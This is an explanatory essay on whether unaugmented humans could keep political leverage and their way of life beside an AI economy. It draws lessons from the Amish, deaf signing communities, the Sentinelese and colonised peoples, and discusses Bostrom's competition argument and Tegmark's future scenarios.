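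Baseline humans could still benefit from other people's leverage. A government that needed augmented workers would have to give them honest courts and fair elections, and if the law treated all citizens alike, baseline humans would have these too. Pensioners benefit from living among workers in roughly the same way. Baseline humans would lose this protection if the law began to treat the two groups differently, for example by giving extra votes to people who passed a difficult test. Duvenaud told Wiblin that rough equality of intelligence has helped make it safe to let other people become more powerful, and augmentation would end that equality.

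People would also have a much stronger reason to augment in this future, because augmenting would put them in the group the government needed. If AI instead replaced nearly everyone, a person who refused to augment would give up almost no political power.

Since AI is improving much faster than any augmentation, augmented people may not stay useful for long unless governments hold AI back. Augmented and unaugmented people therefore both have a reason to bargain while they still have leverage. The workers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model face the same problem. They know their chance to revolt will pass and can't trust the rich to keep paying them afterward, so they insist on getting the vote.

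Temporary deals are easier to win than a constitutional right or a permanent share of AI companies, but they are also easier to lose. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI, but the contract lasted only three years. When it expires, the writers have to bargain again with whatever leverage they have left.

The vote would be worth having only if the machines that replaced soldiers and police obeyed the elected government and the courts. Carvalho suggests choosing some legislators at random from the population. If a fifth of citizens were unaugmented, about a fifth of those legislators would be too, even if no unaugmented candidate could win an election. The unaugmented legislators could insist on public control of AI weapons, but they would need to do so before anyone could safely ignore them.

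## Communities that decline technology, and whether they last

Some communities with very little leverage have turned down technology that their neighbours adopted, and have still kept their way of life for generations. Others shrank or collapsed once a new technology or a stronger society arrived. Comparing them gives some idea of what unaugmented people would need in order to last.

### The Amish

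The Amish are Christians who travel by horse and buggy and limit their use of technologies such as cars and mains electricity. In 1932 Lyle Fletcher, a geography student who studied the Amish of Holmes County, Ohio, expressed "sincere doubts" that their society could survive cars and good roads. The Holmes County community had 13 church districts in 1920 and has nearly 270 today, according to Amish America's *6 Things You Probably Didn’t Know About Ohio’s Largest Amish Community*. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that North America had about 421,200 Amish in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017.

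Few outsiders join, so the growth comes from large families whose children mostly stay. Ignoring early deaths and people who never have children, each generation's size compared with the last is

children per couple × share who stay ÷ 2

Amish couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of children join the church as young adults. With six children per couple and 85% of them joining, each generation is about 2.55 times as large as the one before. At that birth rate, the Amish population would hold steady even if two-thirds of the children left. A secular community with 1.6 children per couple would shrink by about a third each generation, even if 85% of its children stayed.

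The 2022 study *Amish Population Pyramids* found that stricter Amish churches in Holmes County grow faster than ones that accommodate the outside world more. Part of the reason is that stricter families have more children. Women in the strict Dan churches have 7.8 on average, compared with 5.8 in the New Order. The faster growth therefore doesn't prove that strictness makes children more loyal to the church.

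Rapid growth makes it hard to provide farmland for every child. Top-quality Indiana farmland averaged $14,909 an acre in June 2026, according to Purdue University's *Purdue Farmland Values and Cash Rent Survey Results* (2026). At that price, 80-acre farms for five children would cost about $6 million. Schrader Real Estate and Auction Company's *Adams County Indiana farmland brings over $26,000 per acre in Schrader auction* (2026) reports a sale at $26,082 an acre in Adams County, Indiana, which has one of the largest Amish settlements. One auction isn't enough to tell how much Amish demand affected the price.

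Some families move to find cheaper land, and the Amish founded 43 new settlements in the past year. Many more have stopped farming. In Holmes County, Ohio, 71% of men farmed in 1965, but 11.4% of household heads did in 2025. *Occupational Differentiation and Change in an Ohio Amish Settlement* (Foster, 1984) put the share in the state's Geauga settlement at 31% in 1982, and it has since fallen to 5.5%. Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, is an exception at 41%, though that figure probably comes from a 2015 directory.

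Amish people who left farming build houses, run small shops or work in factories that outsiders own. The Young Center's *Occupations* mentions Amish workers in northern Indiana who assemble recreational vehicles, and Amish businesses with annual sales above $5 million. Much of the trade is with outsiders. The McDowell News' *Beyond the Barn* describes a family firm that makes over 1.4 million feet of rope a month, partly for a national chain of shops. The firm's owners, who are New Order Amish, use sophisticated powered machines and ride electric bicycles between their buildings. The Amish choose as a community which technologies to accept, which makes it easier for each family to refuse the rest.

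New trades weaken that control a little. The historian Steven Nolt, who directs the Young Center, notes that older relatives can teach an Amish farmer how to farm, but nobody has inherited advice on being an Amish solar installer. Industry practice therefore determines more of how the work is done.

### Exemptions from the law

The Amish also needed the government to exempt them from some laws. In 1961 US tax agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who refused to pay Social Security tax because he believed the church should support its own members. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of religious groups like his. To qualify, they must give up the benefits, and their group must have existed since 1950 and must support its dependent members.

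Schooling was the other big conflict. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16, but three fathers refused to send theirs after the eighth grade. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. It stressed that the Amish had lived this way for centuries, obeyed the law and supported themselves without welfare. It added that a personal or philosophical rejection of modern life, like Thoreau's at Walden Pond, wouldn't have been enough.

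These exemptions would therefore do very little for an atheist who refused implants, or for any group founded to resist AI. If the Amish came to live on public payments, one of the Court's reasons for excusing them would no longer apply.

Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, thought the Court should have asked what the children wanted. A boy who leaves school at 14 might later struggle to find a job outside the community, so the high retention rate partly reflects how hard it is to leave.

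The Amish vote doesn't explain the exemptions well. WHP 580's *Measuring the Amish Vote in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, 2024* (2026) reports that Amish turnout and the number of Amish votes in the county were both lower in 2024 than in 2020, despite journalists' speculation that the Amish could swing Pennsylvania in that year's presidential election. Sympathetic courts and the small burden of accommodating so few people probably helped more. Even now the Amish are only about 0.1% of the US population.

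### Signing deaf communities

The effect of cochlear implants on deaf communities shows how a way of life can shrink when parents each decide what is best for their own child. The implants, which send electrical signals to the hearing nerve, treat a loss of hearing, so people who have them still count as baseline humans.

In 2004 the linguist Trevor Johnston estimated that about 6,500 deaf people in Australia used sign language, less than half an earlier estimate. He expected the number to fall sharply, because fewer children were becoming deaf and more deaf children were getting cochlear implants or attending ordinary schools. By 2012, according to Tom Humphries and colleagues, about 80% of children born deaf in rich countries received implants.

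Deaf communities can't replace the members they lose to cochlear implants by having more children, because more than 90% of deaf children have hearing parents and most children of deaf parents can hear. Suppose 100 deaf children are born each year in a country where all of them used to learn to sign. If 80 now get implants and only 20 of those learn to sign, along with the 20 who don't get implants, the community gains 40 new signers a year instead of 100. Deaf schools and clubs then close because too few people attend, which gives parents of deaf children another reason to choose an implant.

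Bans on signing did less damage to signing communities than cochlear implants and ordinary schooling have done. In 1880 an international congress of educators in Milan voted to keep sign language out of deaf schools, and for decades afterwards many schools punished children for signing. The children kept signing in the dormitories because they still lived together, whereas a child with an implant at an ordinary school may never meet another signer.

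Later data don't settle whether Johnston was right. In the Australian census, the number of people who reported using Auslan, the country's main sign language, at home rose from about 10,000 in 2016 to about 16,000 in 2021. But the count includes hearing relatives, and the 2021 form asked which languages people "use" instead of "speak", which may have prompted more signers to answer. In the United States, over 100,000 college students take classes in American Sign Language, so a sign language can gain users even as fewer deaf people grow up with it.

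Unaugmented parents would have a big advantage over deaf parents because their children would start out like them. But they might still augment their children if the benefit were as valuable as hearing. An implant that prevented dementia might be that valuable, while embryo selection for a few IQ points is worth far less.

### The Sentinelese

The Sentinelese live on a small Indian island in the Bay of Bengal. They refuse almost all contact and often attack people who land. Nobody has counted them properly, but estimates usually range from 50 to 200.

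Hunter-gatherers mostly lost their land to farmers, who could feed more people from the same area and so tended to win wars. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that some people in the Andaman Islands, including the Sentinelese, escaped this because farmers couldn't yet reach them by sea.

The sea protected the islanders until 1858, when Britain founded a lasting penal colony in the Andamans. Disease and violence have since reduced the Great Andamanese, who lived near it, from several thousand people to about 50 today. The Sentinelese did better, largely because outsiders had little interest in their island. In 1880 a British officer took six of them to the colony. The two adults soon died, and he sent the four children home with presents.

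India now keeps outsiders away. In 2018 islanders killed an American missionary, John Allen Chau, who had paid fishermen to take him to the island. Police arrested the fishermen and left the islanders alone. In 2025 police arrested another American, who had landed briefly and left a can of cola on the beach.

India gives up very little by providing this protection. It has been less careful with Great Nicobar, an island near a major shipping route, where a few hundred Shompen people live mainly by hunting and gathering. In 2022 the government gave environmental clearance for a port, an airport and a new town there.

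The Sentinelese feed themselves, so they are economically viable without wages, property deeds or public payments. But they aren't politically viable, because they have no influence over the government that protects them and probably don't know what it has decided.

### Colonised peoples

Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for a disastrous outcome from AI is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Colonial governments confiscated land, took children from their families, and suppressed religious rituals, hunting, fishing and traditional political institutions. Young people lost the adults they would have learned from. Many communities then suffered from addiction and other serious problems, and their members could neither keep up the old way of life nor fit into the new economy.

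A community can lose its land even after its members receive title to it, as happened in the United States. In 1887 Congress began to divide tribal land into private plots. Native Americans held about 138 million acres that year and about 48 million by 1934. The government sold much of the land as surplus, and many families sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Each sale also left the remaining families with less of a community around them.

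Losing authority seems to be harmful in itself. In 1998 the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde compared youth suicide rates among First Nations in British Columbia. The rates were lower in communities that had more control over services such as schools, health care and policing, or had made more progress on self-government and land claims. Communities with all six features measured had no youth suicides during the five-year study period. These communities were small, and those with fewer problems may have found it easier to gain control, so the link may not be entirely causal.

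Some communities that collapsed later recovered. New Zealand counted about 42,000 Māori in 1896 and more than 880,000 in 2023. Māori have had reserved seats in parliament since 1867, and since the 1980s they have revived schooling in their own language. They are still poorer on average than other New Zealanders.

Colonialism's violence is the weakest part of the comparison with AI. Colonists brought epidemics, and their governments set out to take land and destroy cultures. In an AI economy, buyers could acquire the land legally and have no interest in anyone's rituals. Carvalho also mentions a less extreme precedent, Japan's samurai, whose skill with swords was no match for conscripts with modern rifles. In 1876 the government replaced their stipends with bonds that paid many of them too little to live on. Some samurai rebelled the next year and lost. Many others became officials, teachers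 or police officers, but AGI would leave few such jobs for people.

### The same conditions beside an AI economy

| | Amish | Deaf signers | Sentinelese | Colonised peoples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure land or other base | Farms and shops, though land is short | Deaf schools and clubs, many now closed | A whole island | Lost most of it |
| Exemption or protection in law | For schooling and Social Security | Disability rights | A ban on visitors | Treaties that governments often broke |
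| Tolerant stronger power | Yes | Yes, after long hostility | Yes, since the island has little commercial value | Usually not |
| Children who stay | At least 85% | Most grow up in hearing families | Nowhere else to go | Governments took many away |
| Something to trade | Building work, furniture, food | Ordinary jobs | No need to trade | Often lost with the land |

Developers of AI data centres already compete with farmers for land. Mervin Raudabaugh, a Pennsylvania farmer, turned down $15.7 million from developers for his 261 acres, or $60,000 an acre (Fortune, 2026). A Kentucky family refused $26 million for about half of its 1,200-acre farm, roughly seven times the usual local price (TechSpot). High bids from outside buyers also raise property values, and Ambrook reports that this leaves some farmers who refuse to sell struggling to pay their taxes.

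Raudabaugh sold the right to develop his land to the Lancaster Farmland Trust for just under $2 million. He still owns the farm, but the agreement, called an easement, permanently bars him and every later owner from building a data centre on it. Challenges to such easements have so far failed in Pennsylvania's courts, according to The Land Report's *Pennsylvania Farmer Rejects $15 Million Offer*. The World Food Policy Center reports that Lancaster County's own programme and the trust, which caters to Amish farmers, have together protected about 125,000 acres in the county.

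Easements keep a community from disappearing one sale at a time, which was the problem Native American families had. But they require only that someone farm the land, and a company with robots could do that. To keep people on the land, a community would have to own it jointly or limit who could buy it. Taxing farmland according to what it earns as a farm, as Pennsylvania already allows, would help with rising property taxes.

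Trade looks less secure than land. Suppose an Amish family needs $20,000 a year in cash for taxes, medical bills and materials, and earns it by selling 20 tables at a profit of $1,000 each. If robots make equally good tables so cheaply that the family's profit falls to $200 a table, it has to sell 100. Some buyers would pay more for a table made by an Amish carpenter, but their number might not keep up with the number of Amish carpenters, which doubles about every 20 years.

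A community that grows its own food can survive a collapse in trade, much like the zone without AGI in Restrepo's model. Most Amish families no longer could. They overcame a shortage of land by moving from farms to businesses, which depend on outside customers.

Tolerating these communities would still be cheap. Owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, according to Trammell and Patel. If a country set aside 1% of its land, of average value, for unaugmented people, it would give up at most about 0.05% of national income. If competition for land raised the owners' share to 30% of income, the cost would be 0.3%. A rich society could afford this, but the unaugmented people couldn't do much if it changed its mind.

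Assadi discusses one way to make such promises more reliable. The political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues propose that countries signing a climate treaty deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke the treaty. A government or a group of AI companies could similarly deposit shares that would go to the residents of a protected area if anyone violated its borders. This would work only if the stronger side did not control whoever held the deposit.

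Keeping their children might be the hardest condition for these communities to meet. Amish teenagers who leave today get a car, a phone and a job they have to compete for. If leaving brought a generous public income and an extra 50 years of healthy life, far more of them might go. With six children per couple, the Amish could maintain their numbers if only 35% of children stayed, but at that rate a community with two children per couple would shrink by about two-thirds each generation.

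A community can reduce this pressure by accepting some of what its children would leave for. The Amish use hospitals, so nobody has to leave the church to have surgery. Unaugmented people could likewise accept new medicines and reject changes to healthy minds. They could also let people who leave come back. An Amish teenager who tries life outside for a year can return and join the church, but someone who leaves an unaugmented community and gets a permanent implant could rejoin only if the community relaxed its rules.

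### Bostrom on evolutionary competition

A community could meet all these conditions for a century and still eventually be outcompeted. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom argues that competition might eliminate everything people care about, even if intelligent life kept flourishing in other ways.

1. Minds that run on computers can copy and edit themselves, so they will vary and pass on their traits quickly.
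2. Those that devote the most effort to gaining resources and making copies will become more common.
3. Much of what people value, such as friendship, play, art and perhaps even consciousness, may not help with this.
4. So minds that keep these things will tend to lose out to minds that don't.
5. A group that tries to opt out alone will only fall behind, so preventing this outcome may require control over everyone.

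In one of his scenarios, uploaded people hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized software until nobody conscious is left. In another, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work.

The argument is strongest when it claims that minds that spend part of their income on enjoyment will own a shrinking share of all wealth, though they could still grow richer. Bostrom recognizes that losing share is different from dying out. Baseline humans could survive on a tiny share if others respected their property, but in a fully competitive world, anyone who took that property would grow faster than those who respected it.

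Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a dominant AI or a set of global rules that everyone enforces. A singleton could tax minds that did nothing but expand and subsidize those that lived in ways people value.

A singleton, meaning a single authority over the whole world, might be worse than the problem it is meant to solve. Bostrom points out in *What is a Singleton?* that a state that ruins its economy today may fall behind other states, whereas a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilization. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's similar warning that a worldwide totalitarian government could stagnate without falling behind anyone. If such a government decided that refusing augmentation was a form of child neglect, unaugmented people would have no other country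 to move to.

Assadi thinks two other things could also prevent what he calls an evolutionary future, one that almost nobody would have chosen. Separate states could agree to forbid practices that are competitive but harmful, or defence could become so much easier than attack that slow-growing groups could safely ignore fast-growing ones. If at least one of the three is necessary, then

chance of an evolutionary future ≥ chance of no world government × chance of no strong agreement × chance of no strong defensive advantage

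where each chance assumes that the earlier remedies have failed. Someone who put them at 60%, 60% and 70% should think an evolutionary future at least 25% likely, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers. His point is that people need to be very confident about at least one of the three remedies to dismiss the danger.

One objection is that modern societies keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi mentions countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer. He replies that the freedom to keep such practices may be temporary. People can sustain inefficient choices while incomes are far above subsistence, and technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate every bad practice. If growth and innovation eventually stopped, competition would have time to eliminate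 them.

AI might also help people escape competition. Assadi suggests that AI systems could preserve a society's values indefinitely, since the systems needn't age or die and people could restore an earlier version of any system whose goals had drifted. This could permanently protect unaugmented people or permanently exclude them, depending on which values were preserved.

Assadi uses farming as an example of an evolutionary future that has already happened. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farmers replaced hunter-gatherers almost everywhere. This took thousands of years, and a similar process among people would hardly affect anyone alive today. But digital minds could go through many generations in a single human lifetime.

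### The range of outcomes

The physicist Max Tegmark sets out a dozen possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In the one he calls libertarian utopia, property rights keep the peace between humans, machines and mixtures of the two. Some zones are for machines only, some are mixed, and some are for humans only. The human-only zones ban enhanced people and machines as intelligent as humans. Poverty and most diseases have nearly disappeared there, and many residents are happy, though they know little about what happens elsewhere.

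Other scenarios in the book treat people who decline technology quite differently. Under a benevolent AI dictator, people can move between sectors with different ways of life, including a traditional one where they farm and fish without fear of famine. In the zookeeper scenario, a powerful AI keeps some humans alive much as people keep animals. In a third, humanity returns to simple, Amish-style technology, and nobody builds superhuman AI.

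| Outcome for baseline humans | What it would take | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Full participation: they work, vote and hold office beside everyone else | Work that buyers want people to do, and politics they can follow | The Amish in part, since they trade freely but mostly stay out of politics |
| Comfortable dependence: they live well on property or public payments but decide little | Owners or governments that keep paying | Citizens of rich oil monarchies |
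| Protected enclave: they run their own affairs in a limited area | Land they can't easily lose, children who stay, and a stronger power that keeps its promises | The Amish and the Sentinelese |
| Marginalisation: they survive without a decent income or a say | Nothing beyond neglect | Many colonised peoples |
| Disappearance: no baseline humans remain | Violence, or a steady loss of children to augmentation | The near-disappearance of the Great Andamanese |

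One of these outcomes can lead to another. A comfortable dependant becomes marginal if the payments stop, and an enclave can lose its land. Outcomes could also differ between groups. A religious community with a strong tradition and six children per family might sustain an enclave, while unaugmented people scattered through the cities live on a basic income and their children become augmented.

Tegmark's human-only zones would be vulnerable because the machines outside would be far more capable than the residents. Tegmark himself questions why those machines would go on respecting human property. A zone that banned advanced AI couldn't use it for defence or to check what its neighbours were planning. Residents could reduce the danger by keeping AI advisers and guards at the border while doing without them at home, much as some Amish families keep a telephone outside the house. They would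 then depend on machines they didn't understand, although they would at least have chosen them.

A community can disappear without any injustice. If every generation had good land, equal rights and a real choice, but a third of its children left to augment, a community with two children per couple would shrink from 100,000 people to about 1,700 in ten generations. Stopping the decline would mean making it harder for children to leave.
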